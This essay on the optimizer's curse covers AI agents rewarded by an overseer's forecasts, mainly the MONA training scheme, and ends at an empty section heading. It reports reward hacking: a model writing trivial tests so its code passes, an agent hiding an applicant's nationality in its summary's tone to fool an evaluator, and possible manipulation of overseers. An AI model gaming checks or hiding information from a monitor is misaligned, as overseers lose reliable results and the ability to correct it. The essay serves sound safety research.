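# The optimizer's curse in AI agents trained on an overseer's value forecasts

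## Rewarding an agent for what an overseer expects

When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option tends to be worth less than its estimate. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. It occurs even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average, because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its value was overestimated.

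The optimizer's curse matters for one proposed way of training AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. An overseer (a person, an AI model, or both together) forecasts how much an action the agent proposes will help in the long run, and gives the agent that forecast as a reward. The agent learns to favour actions with high forecasts, and the overseer will have overestimated a disproportionate share of those actions.

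### A booking agent

Suppose an agent has to book a table for four on Friday evening through a restaurant's website. From the first page, it can click "Book", follow a link to an outside reservation service, click "Menu", or fill in a contact form. The overseer scores each action before seeing its result. The score is the overseer's estimate, as a percentage, of the chance that the user ends up with the right table.

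That score is the value forecast, f. The true value, v, is what the action would be worth on average if the agent took it, judged by what the overseer cares about. The forecast error is e = f − v, so a positive error is an overestimate. With some invented numbers:

| Action | True value v | Forecast f | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Book" | 80 | 76 | −4 |
| Go to the outside service | 70 | 84 | +14 |
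| Click "Menu" | 55 | 50 | −5 |
| Fill in the contact form | 40 | 35 | −5 |

The errors add up to zero, so on average this overseer is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. The agent still learns to go to the outside service because that action has the highest forecast, and it is the only action the overseer overrated.

### How MONA uses the forecast

The clearest version of this training scheme is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed at Google DeepMind. It modifies reinforcement learning, the standard method in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximizes

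r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards,

where s is the agent's current situation and r(s, a) is the reward for taking a there. (Designers often discount the later rewards.) MONA drops the sum and puts a forecast in its place. At each step, separately, it maximizes

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a).

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the approval reward, which the paper defines as the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved future prospects. In the booking task, the immediate reward is zero until a reservation goes through, so the choice on the first page depends only on the approval reward, shown as f in the table. Training only approximates the maximum, by making high-scoring actions more likely.

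Both objectives can produce an agent that acts with the future in mind, but in different ways. In *MONA*, a blog post on the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the usual way "foresight-via-optimization". The algorithm discovers which early actions lead to high rewards later, whether or not anyone understands why. MONA relies on "foresight-via-reward", in which an early action is rewarded only because the overseer could see that it would be useful.

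MONA gives up the first kind of foresight to prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues worry most about multi-step reward hacking, in which the hack requires at least two steps together. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the experimenters graded with those same tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them but did badly on better tests it had never seen. With MONA, the experimenters kept the rewards identical but gave the test-writing step no credit for making the coding step easy. This model had a lower measured reward but did better on the unseen tests.

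For this to work, the overseer has to make the forecast without seeing the outcome. Scoring the outcome instead would put the sum of later rewards back into the objective, along with the incentive to hack them. A less obvious way of using outcomes also failed in a second experiment, where a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. When they set the approval reward by having a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision, the agent learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary, which the frozen model detected.

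Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself and approves only actions that would help it do so. At the other end, it plays out the whole task in the real environment and scores the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers expect the right choice will often be the second safest, where the overseer predicts how useful an action will be given that the agent will continue from there. To make that prediction, the overseer can hear the agent's explanation, commission research or open a prediction market, though traders might price in a hack without flagging it. In the discussion under the blog post, one author would even let the overseer of a computer-using agent see the screen that follows each click, to catch careless mistakes.

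The independence that blocks the hacks also leaves the overseer's own mistakes uncorrected. If the outside reservation service tends to fail two screens later, ordinary reinforcement learning will eventually penalize the click that led there. Under MONA, the click keeps its 84 points until the overseer changes the forecast. The author who discussed the next screen also considered a restaurant booking in which an inattentive overseer approves a pointless click on "Menu". He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful, since the overseer sees the history and can approve going back. That seems right for mistakes that are easy to reverse, but it is less reassuring when the overseer repeats an overestimate every time the same kind of action comes up.

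### Limits, and whether anyone uses it

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming experiment, an agent could still write code that recognized each expected test and returned the stored answer, and a chatbot could still flatter its user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their causal model of the training setup, a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states and rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives now, for instance by making a human rater think well of a bad action. They advise keeping steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

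This approach also reduces performance, because an agent that earns credit only for plans the overseer can appreciate will miss good plans whose value the overseer cannot see. One example is Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players first took for a blunder. Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since an agent may have picked up long-range goals in some other way.

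In 2025 the MONA team did not recommend the method for the systems of that time. They wrote that the downside risks were limited and that developers would do better to improve their monitoring first. Part of that reasoning is now out of date. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) cites developers' own documentation showing that recent frontier models hack their rewards, in some cases causing real-world incidents.

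No developer appears to have reported training a deployed model with MONA. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which set out Google DeepMind's safety plans in April 2025, presented it as research. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) still describes it as a strategy the team is exploring, although the post makes a point of noting which other work has reached production. This is decent evidence that MONA has not been used in production, but it is not conclusive, because Shah and Farquhar also say that most of their work on developing mitigations goes unpublished. The core MONA team moved on to other projects soon after the paper. An independent follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), tested the method only in a small grid world. Its best agent with a learned overseer never hacked the reward but did the intended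 task only 11.9% of the time, after very little training.

The optimizer's curse applies wherever a score given in advance determines which action is chosen, so it matters even if MONA is not widely adopted. For example, it applies to best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. MONA is a convenient case to study because all of the overseer's guidance about the future comes from the forecast.

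### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

The idea of the "winner's curse" came from the oil business. In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of the oil company Arco published what AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* calls the seminal paper on it. They argued that the highest bidder for an oil lease tends to be a company that has overvalued it. A company's estimates could therefore be right on average over all the tracts it bid on and still be too high for the tracts it won. *On Competitive Bidding*, published in 1975, modeled the hypothesis formally and found that it held well beyond oil leases.

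In 1974, K. C. Brown applied the idea from auctions to capital budgeting in a two-page note on why revenue estimates for investment projects look biased. A firm adopts the projects with the best estimates, so the adopted projects fall short of those estimates even without rival bidders. Harrison and March brought the pattern into the study of organizations in 1984, calling it "postdecision surprises". Smith and Winkler gave the effect its present name in *The optimizer’s curse* (2006). They thought their own field, decision analysis, had not properly understood it, and suspected it was one reason decision-makers grow sceptical of analysts' numbers. The statistician Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that he published much the same analysis a year after theirs in "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", which received three citations in twenty years.

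The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse share the same arithmetic but arise in different situations. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, distinguishes them by who judges what. In an auction, many evaluators judge one item. If the item is worth the same to all of them and only their random errors differ, the highest estimate is the one with the largest error. Among ten such bidders, one with a perfect estimate would win only when the other nine all erred low, about one time in five hundred. An overseer is a single evaluator judging many actions that differ in true value, so a high forecast partly reflects a good action and only partly an upward error.

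An overestimate also harms an overseer differently than it harms an oil company bidding on a tract. A company that bids what it thinks the tract is worth overpays by the amount of its overestimate. The overseer is harmed only if the overestimate leads the agent to pass up a better action, and a forecast can be far too high without doing that.

### Disappointment and regret

Disappointment and regret measure these harms separately. Disappointment is the chosen action's forecast value minus its true value, and expected disappointment is the average of this difference over many choices. Regret is the true value of the best available action minus the true value of the chosen one.

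In the booking example, the agent uses the outside service, which has a forecast of 84 and a true value of 70, so the disappointment is 14 points. Clicking "Book" was worth 80, so the regret is 10 points. Now suppose the overseer had instead forecast 92 for "Book" and 4 points too low for each of the other actions. The agent would click "Book", which is the best action. The disappointment would be 12 points, nearly as large as before, but the regret would be zero.

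*Optimizer’s curse*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Smith and Winkler's first illustration, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85, but there is no reason for regret because no other option would have been better.

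The two can even move in opposite directions. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives results for three options whose true values lie an equal distance apart, with the same random errors as before:

| Distance between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

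As the distance goes from 0 to 1, expected disappointment falls by about a third. Expected regret rises from zero to about 0.3, because a wrong choice now loses some value and the chooser still makes one 27% of the time. At larger distances, mistakes become rare and regret falls too.

A short calculation shows which errors can do which kind of harm. Write c for the chosen action and b for the best one. The agent chose c, so its forecast was at least as high: v_c + e_c ≥ v_b + e_b. Rearranged, this gives

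regret = v_b − v_c ≤ e_c − e_b.

Regret cannot exceed the overseer's overestimate of the chosen action minus its overestimate of the best action, so the agent chooses worse only if the overseer misjudges some actions by more than others. If the overseer overestimates every action by 20 points, the errors cancel and the agent chooses the same action, but disappointment rises by 20 points.

Disappointment is the easier of the two harms to measure, because an overseer only has to compare forecasts with later outcomes. Measuring regret would require knowing what the untaken actions were worth, which the record of a training run does not normally contain. Even an agent that always picked the best action could repeatedly get outcomes below forecast, so these shortfalls do not by themselves show that training has taught the agent to choose badly.

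## How large the overestimate of the chosen action is

The shortfall from selection alone depends mainly on how noisy the forecasts are compared with the real differences between actions. The number of actions the agent chooses from also matters, though less than one might expect.

### Why unbiased forecasts still disappoint

As before, c is the action with the highest forecast and b is the action with the highest true value. Whatever the errors turn out to be, f_c ≥ f_b, because the agent takes the highest forecast, and v_c ≤ v_b, because no action is worth more than the best one. The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out in one line, combines these two facts:

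f_c − v_c ≥ f_c − v_b ≥ f_b − v_b.

The left side is the disappointment, and the right side is the error in the forecast for the best action. If the overseer made all the forecasts many times, with the true values fixed and fresh errors each time, the best action would stay the same, so its error would average zero if the forecasts are unbiased. The disappointment is never smaller than that error, so the average disappointment is at least zero. It is above zero as long as a worse action sometimes gets a higher forecast than the best one.

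In the booking example, the agent chooses the outside service (forecast 84, true value 70) even though "Book" is better (forecast 76, true value 80). The inequality is then 14 ≥ 4 ≥ −4.

This proof works for errors of any shape. They need not be normally distributed, independent of each other or equally large for every action.

To show where the bias comes from, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, write it as a sum over the options, which in the notation used here is

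E[e_c] = Σ_i P(c = i) · E[e_i | c = i].

The sum uses the average error of the outside service's forecast over only the occasions when the agent chooses that service. The agent chooses it more often when the overseer has overrated it, so the forecast can be too high on average on those occasions even if its average error over all occasions is zero.

Chou and colleagues, who studied randomized experiments at Netflix, warn that collecting more experiments does not remove the bias. It only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and the bias shrinks only if each experiment gets more data. Likewise, an overseer cannot remove the overestimate by averaging over more training episodes. To reduce it, the overseer would have to forecast each action more accurately.

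The middle term of the proof, f_c − v_b, also averages at least zero, so the winning forecast tends to exceed even what the best available action is worth. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, reach this result from Jensen's inequality, since the maximum is a convex function. They also use the term to connect disappointment with regret:

f_c − v_c = (f_c − v_b) + (v_b − v_c).

The last bracket is the regret. Of the 14 points of disappointment in the booking example, 4 are the amount by which the winning forecast exceeded the value of the best option on the page, and the other 10 are regret.

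### Equal options and separated options

The proof gives the direction of the bias but not its size. In Smith and Winkler's case of three options all worth zero, the expected disappointment of 0.85 is simply the average of the largest of three draws from a standard normal distribution. For N draws, this average is

κ_N = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. Any of the N draws could be the largest. If it has the value x, the other N − 1 must all fall below x, which happens with probability Φ(x)^(N−1). Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general formula and a few lines of code to evaluate it.

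κ_N is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If N actions are equally good and the forecast errors have standard deviation σ_e, the expected disappointment is κ_N σ_e. So if an overseer's forecasts are typically off by 10 points, it will overrate the winner of four equally good actions by about 10 points and the winner of 1,000 by about 32.

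Smith and Winkler call equal true values "in a sense, the worst possible case", and expected disappointment falls as the options' true values move apart. Their 2006 paper greatly overstated how fast it falls because of a simulation error. The paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a separation of one standard deviation of noise, and 0.05 instead of 0.21 for two. The larger figures, also shown above, come from the correction Smith and Winkler published after Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the error. Ben-Haim's lecture notes still reproduce the old numbers.

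In the corrected figures, the expected disappointment hardly falls at first as the separation between options grows, and it is still 0.78 at a separation of 0.4. At a separation of 1.4, the best option wins 83% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.39. Some of that comes from correct choices, because even the best option is more likely to win when its own forecast is too high. An overseer relying on the published figures would have wrongly concluded that it could ignore the problem once its options differed by about as much as its typical error.

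### How much of a high forecast is real

An overseer does not normally know how far apart the true values are, so it is more useful to treat them as random too. Suppose the true values of N candidate actions are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ_v. The overseer adds to each an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ_e, the same for every candidate. The forecasts then have variance σ_v² + σ_e², and the highest of them is on average

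m + κ_N √(σ_v² + σ_e²).

Some of this lead over the mean reflects a better action, and the rest is error. The share that is real is the reliability of the forecasts,

ρ = σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²).

In this model, the average true value of all actions that receive a given forecast f is m + ρ(f − m). The factor ρ is the slope of the line that best predicts true value from forecast. It equals the covariance of the two, which is σ_v² because the errors are unrelated to the true values, divided by the variance of the forecasts. The same formula holds for the winner. The other forecasts depend only on other actions and other errors, so once the overseer knows the winner's forecast, learning that it beat the others gives no further information about the winner's true value.

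The winner's lead therefore divides into two parts:

- true value above the mean: κ_N σ_v² / √(σ_v² + σ_e²)
- expected disappointment: κ_N σ_e² / √(σ_v² + σ_e²)

For example, suppose the average candidate is worth 50 points, and the true values and forecast errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the reliability is one half. The highest of 16 forecasts will average 75 points. The action with that forecast will be worth 62.5 points on average, which is 12.5 less than its forecast but 12.5 more than the average candidate.

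The next table repeats this calculation for other cases. All values are in units of σ_v, and the forecast and the true value are measured from the mean.

| Noise | Candidates N | Highest forecast | True value of that action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ_e = σ_v (ρ = 0.5) | 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| | 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| | 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| | 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
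| σ_e = 2σ_v (ρ = 0.2) | 4 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 1.84 |
| | 16 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| | 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| | 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

Adding candidates makes the lead larger but doesn't change the share of it that is real. Going from 4 candidates to 1,000 multiplies every figure by about 3.1, while that share stays at 50% or 20%.

Noise has a more misleading effect. With 16 candidates, doubling the noise raises the winning forecast from 2.50 to 3.95 but lowers the true value of the chosen action from 1.25 to 0.79. High forecasts for the chosen actions are therefore poor evidence that either the overseer or the agent is doing well. The less accurate overseer would also need more than 200 candidates to find an action as good as the one the more accurate overseer finds among 16.

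The bottom rows don't apply literally to a score with an upper limit. If the average candidate is worth 50 points and σ_v is 10, the last row implies a winning forecast of about 122, which is impossible for a percentage. Real forecasts would cluster below 100, and many candidates would be nearly tied.

### Errors that all candidates share

So far each forecast has had its own error, but some mistakes affect every candidate at once. If the overseer does not realize that the restaurant is almost full on Friday, it will overrate every way of booking a table there. Smith and Winkler give the example of an oil company comparing ways to develop a field, where every estimate depends on the same guess about how much oil the field holds.

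The forecast for action i is f_i = v_i + s + e_i, where v_i is the action's true value, s is the error shared by all the actions, and e_i is the error specific to action i. The shared error does not change which action the agent chooses, but it shifts the overseer's forecast for that action by s, on top of the overestimate from selection. If s is positive on some tasks and negative on others, it averages out over many tasks.

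Smith and Winkler show how the overestimate depends on the relationship between the errors, using two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the higher estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so its average error is zero. If the errors are always opposite, the chooser always picks the estimate that is too high, so the overestimate is always the full fixed amount.

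For choosing between actions, σ_e should include only the errors that differ between candidates for the same decision, because errors they share can't affect the choice. Suppose an overseer's errors across many tasks have the same variance as the true values of the candidates within a task, but half of that variance comes from errors shared by all the candidates in a task. With 16 candidates, the chosen action is then worth 1.44σ_v more than average and the expected disappointment is 0.72σ_v, whereas the table gives 1.25σ_v for both. Someone who judged this overseer by its total error would underrate its ability to pick actions.

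Machine-learning teams face a similar mixture when they score several models on one validation set, which is made up of examples they keep out of training. An unusually easy set raises all the scores together without favouring any model. But chance also affects each model's score on the particular examples differently, so the winner's score is still too high on average, as *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) shows.

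A shared error can still cause a bad decision if the overseer uses the forecast for something other than ranking. For instance, the overseer might let the agent continue only if the best action scores at least 70, and otherwise ask the user to phone the restaurant. Overrating every action by 10 points would let the agent continue with tasks that it should have handed back to the user.

### More candidates still lead to better actions

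In the equal-noise model, the true value of the chosen action is on average m + κ_N σ_v √ρ. Since κ_N rises with N, considering more candidates improves the expected result unless the forecasts carry no information. With σ_e = σ_v, going from 16 candidates to 1,000 raises the average true value of the chosen action from 1.25 σ_v to 2.29 σ_v above the mean. The disappointment rises by the same amount. Someone who watched only the gap between forecasts and outcomes would think the extra search had made the choices worse, although the chosen actions had become much better.

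The overseer could not choose better with the same forecasts. The expected true value of an action, m + ρ(f − m), rises with its forecast, so the action with the highest forecast also has the highest expected true value. Subtracting the expected overestimate would make the reported value more accurate, but the agent would still take the same action.

The best of N candidates is worth κ_N σ_v more than average, and the agent obtains only a fraction √ρ of that advantage, which is 71% when σ_e = σ_v and 45% when σ_e = 2σ_v. Expected regret therefore also grows with N, because a larger pool contains better actions to miss. In the less noisy case it is 0.52σ_v for 16 candidates and 0.95σ_v for 1,000. In this model, the chosen action falls short of its forecast on average, but choosing from a larger pool does not make its expected true value worse. This conclusion can fail if some forecasts are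 noisier than others or if a few errors are enormous.

### What companies found when they launched the winners

Some of the best evidence on the size of the effect comes from A/B tests, in which a company shows a new version of a website or app to a random group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The company launches the changes that test well. It may then add up their measured effects to see how much a team has achieved, and this total will be too high.

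Lee and Shen addressed this problem at Airbnb in *Winner's Curse* (2018). According to *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2021), their method estimates how much bias the selection is expected to add and subtracts it from the combined effect of a group of launches. It can't correct the effect of each launch.

A launch rule of this kind differs a little from picking the best of N, because a change has to clear a threshold k instead of beating other changes. Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner’s Curse*, gives the resulting bias. If a change has true effect v and the company launches it only when the estimate exceeds k, the average overestimate among launches is

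σ_e φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (k − v)/σ_e.

With a common threshold of 1.96σ_e, a change that has no effect rarely passes, but when it does, its effect is overestimated by 2.3σ_e. The overestimate is 0.8σ_e for a change whose true effect equals the threshold, and only 0.05σ_e for one whose true effect is 4σ_e.

Kessler then corrected the results of Amazon's 2023 tests, using the same reliability weight as the normal model above but letting the noise differ between tests. The corrected total effect of all the launches was 41.3% of the measured total, so nearly 60% of the apparent benefit was overestimation. If the average tested change had no effect, that percentage would correspond to a reliability of about 0.4, which lies between the two cases in the table.

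The correction also changed how teams compared with each other. It reduced one product group's measured impact to 58% of the original figure and another's to 20%, so a company that set budgets by the uncorrected figures would have given the second group too much credit.

Kessler estimated the Amazon figure with a model and did not rerun the tests. The model assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution. In Kessler's simulations, the corrected total was usually closer to the truth than the raw total even when that assumption was wrong. The correction failed to reduce the bias only when the company had understated the variance of the true effects by a factor of more than four. A large overestimate at Amazon is therefore quite credible, but the third decimal place of the figure is unreliable.

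Repeating an experiment avoids the need for such assumptions. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) tested four popular design ideas in eight large experiments, with a median of 2.4 million users each. All eight effects were substantially smaller than those reported earlier. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. Kohavi (2026) describes an extreme case in which a study of 919 visits had reported an effect of 55%, but in three replications with about two to three million users each, the effects were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%.

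These gaps are probably larger than a typical company should expect. Somebody found the earlier claims striking enough to publicize, and nobody knows how many duller results were passed over. Some of the designs may also work better on other websites, although Kohavi and colleagues think small, noisy experiments are a more likely explanation for the gaps.

Deng and colleagues had a cleaner comparison, since they knew every experiment in the pool. They took 1,026 experiments by one product team and randomly split the users of each into two halves. They then selected the 168 experiments in which the first half showed an effect with a p-value below 0.1, a fairly loose standard of significance. The second half played no part in the selection, so its estimates were unbiased, and they were on average closer to zero than the first half's. The gap was wider in experiments with fewer users, as the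 reliability formula predicts.

Deng and colleagues found that the largest estimates needed less correction than the normal model predicts. With a fixed amount of noise, that model removes the same fraction of every estimate, so the largest estimates get the largest corrections. They concluded that very large true effects are more common than a normal distribution allows. If a few of an agent's possible actions are similarly outstanding, an overseer can trust its highest forecasts more than the table suggests. If the rare extremes are in the overseer's own errors, it should trust those forecasts less.

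## When noisy forecasts lead to worse actions

In the equal-noise model, choosing from more candidates leads to better actions because a higher forecast always means a higher expected true value. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show how much depends on this. They write the average true value of the action that best-of-N sampling chooses as

V_N = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

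Here Q(u) is the average true value of the candidates whose forecast beats a share u of all forecasts. As N grows, the weight N u^(N−1) shifts towards u = 1, and with 64 candidates about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. If Q never falls as u rises, adding candidates never lowers the expected true value of the chosen action, whatever the distribution of errors. Q can fall near u = 1 when some actions are harder to judge than others or when a few errors are enormous, and both are common in forecasts.

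### When some actions are harder to judge

An overseer that has seen thousands of bookings through a restaurant's own website can judge a click there quite precisely. Its forecast for a booking service it has never seen is closer to a guess. Suppose the agent can choose from ten familiar actions and ten unfamiliar ones. The true values in both groups are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and all the forecasts are unbiased, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar actions and 2 for unfamiliar ones. Applying the normal model to each group separately gives:

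| Group | Noise σ_e | Reliability ρ | Highest forecast | True value of that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar actions | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| Ten unfamiliar actions | 2 | 0.2 | 3.44 | 0.69 |

The best-looking unfamiliar action has twice the forecast of the best-looking familiar one but half its true value. If the agent picks the action with the highest of all twenty forecasts, it chooses an unfamiliar action 89% of the time and gets an average value of 0.86. It would average 1.38 if it ignored the unfamiliar actions. Those actions are as good as the familiar ones on average, so the loss comes entirely from how the agent compares the forecasts.

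In the mixed pool, Q does fall at high forecasts. An action with a forecast of 2.2 is worth 0.86 on average, while one with a forecast of 3.4 is worth only 0.80, because nearly all forecasts that high belong to unfamiliar actions. An overseer that knew how noisy each forecast was could discount those for unfamiliar actions more heavily, and the agent would then get about 1.4 from the same twenty actions.

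A commenter on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this problem with a small example about boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, so five of these boxes look better than the first.

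In these examples, the amount of noise doesn't depend on how good an option is. The results can be much worse if bad actions are the hardest to judge. Gui and colleagues simulated candidates whose errors were normally distributed but about seven times as large for the worst candidates as for the best. In four of six such settings, the true value of the chosen candidate rose at first and then fell as the number of candidates increased to 512. The largest fall was 1.9 standard deviations of true value, which left the choice worse than a random pick. A very high forecast usually requires a large error, and the worst candidates were the most likely to have one, so with unlimited candidates the choice would converge on the worst one available.

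An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the problem. Rank accuracy measures how often the forecasts put candidates in the right order, and it was still 0.83 in one of the failing settings.

### Rare errors that are very large

Now suppose the overseer's forecasts are exact for 99 of 100 actions, whose true values again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining action is worth zero, but the overseer forecasts 10. That action might lead to an advertisement that looks just like a booking confirmation.

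Whenever one of these misjudged actions is in the pool, the agent takes it. The chance that a pool of N candidates contains none is 0.99^N, and in that case the agent takes the best action, which is worth κ_N on average. The expected true value of its choice is therefore 0.99^N κ_N. The last column of the table shows the expected true value if the errors were normal with the same standard deviation (almost exactly 1).

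| Candidates N | Forecast of chosen action | True value, rare errors | True value, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.35 | 1.39 | 1.09 |
| 25 | 3.75 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 7.26 | 0.92 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 2.29 |

With rare errors, the true value peaks at about 1.5 when N is between 20 and 30. After that, κ_N rises too slowly to make up for the growing chance of a misjudged action. The forecast of the chosen action rises throughout.

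The two overseers have the same reliability, about one half, but the one with rare errors is better for small pools of candidates and useless for large ones. An overseer therefore can't use reliability to judge how hard the agent may safely select, because reliability averages over all the candidates, while selection depends on the few with the highest forecasts.

Rare errors are also hard to find by checking. Someone who audited 50 randomly chosen actions would have a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if the overseer misjudges a share π of candidates, the expected true value of the action chosen from N candidates changes by at most Nπ times the range of true values. The effect is too small to notice when N is much smaller than 1/π. They conclude that testing with up to a given number of candidates cannot rule out a decline when there are more.

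### Light and heavy tails

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, identify which kinds of error cause this collapse. They assume that the forecast is f = v + e, where the true value v and the error e are independent. They then study how the expected true value of actions whose forecast exceeds a threshold t changes as t grows very large. Raising the threshold has much the same effect as taking the best of more and more candidates.

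Whether noisy forecasts lead to worse actions depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A normal distribution has a light tail. Among draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least 5 above it. If the value v and the error e are both standard normal, a forecast of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a value of 5 and an error of 5 as from a value of 0 and an error of 10. In this case, selecting for high forecasts also selects for high values.

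In a heavy-tailed distribution, an error that is already large could easily have been larger. Suppose e instead follows a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. The comparison reverses, and a value of 0 with an error of 10 is about 20,000 times as likely as an even split between value and error, so extremely high forecasts now mostly indicate extreme errors.

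Thomas and Kwa give two results:

- If the tail of e is lighter than exponential, the expected true value grows without limit as t rises, provided that v itself has no upper limit.
- If e is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger technical sense and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of v, the expected true value returns to E[v], the average over all actions.

They call the second outcome catastrophic, because the agent ends up no better off than if it had ignored the forecasts. The outcome depends on how the two tails compare. If v's tail is heavier by a wide enough margin, extreme forecasts mostly indicate extremely good actions.

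These results describe the limit of many candidates, which can be far beyond any real search. The error in the advertisement example never exceeds 10, so it counts as light-tailed, but it would take about 10²³ candidates to find a genuine action worth more than 10. For any realistic N, the error behaves like a heavy-tailed one.

Gui and colleagues study finite numbers of candidates when true values have an upper limit, as when each candidate either succeeds or fails. With normal errors, best-of-N keeps improving towards that limit. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off. With Student-t errors, it rises, peaks and falls back to the average. When half of the candidates are correct, the best N is 5, 11 and about 23 for one, three and five degrees of freedom, respectively. More degrees of freedom mean lighter tails, and with 30 the simulated curve was still rising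 at 512 candidates, although it must eventually fall. Making the errors three times larger barely changed the best N but reduced the benefit of selection.

Independence is the weakest assumption in this theory. Thomas and Kwa say that real forecasts will violate it, because more complicated plans probably have larger effects and are also harder to evaluate. In some areas, better options may be easier to evaluate. A formal mathematical proof, for example, can be both excellent and easy to check. Independence guarantees that the selected action is, on average, no worse than a random one. Without it, the choice can be worse than random even if the overseer is unbiased, as in the simulations where the worst candidates had the largest errors.

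A reviewer of the post objected that the added-noise model is too simple. The reviewer argued that skilful manipulation in a proposal may make a usually reliable judge fail completely, in a way that won't resemble random error. This seems right for a capable agent trained against an overseer. The theory is still useful as a warning about the normal model, which Thomas and Kwa call a misleading default because its tails are lighter than those of most real quantities.

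### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

All of these failures are cases of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, two of which matter most here.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so selecting on the measure also selects for the difference between the two. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The ordinary optimizer's curse and the unequal-noise example are both regressional. Thomas and Kwa also classify their heavy-tailed errors as regressional, which shows that regressional Goodhart is not always mild.

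Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches cases where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, an overseer might learn from ordinary tasks that agents do better when they gather more information, and then give its highest forecasts to an agent that never stops gathering it. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

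The other two mechanisms are causal and adversarial. In the causal case, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't affect the goal. In the adversarial case, someone games the measure.

### The 2022 reward-model experiments

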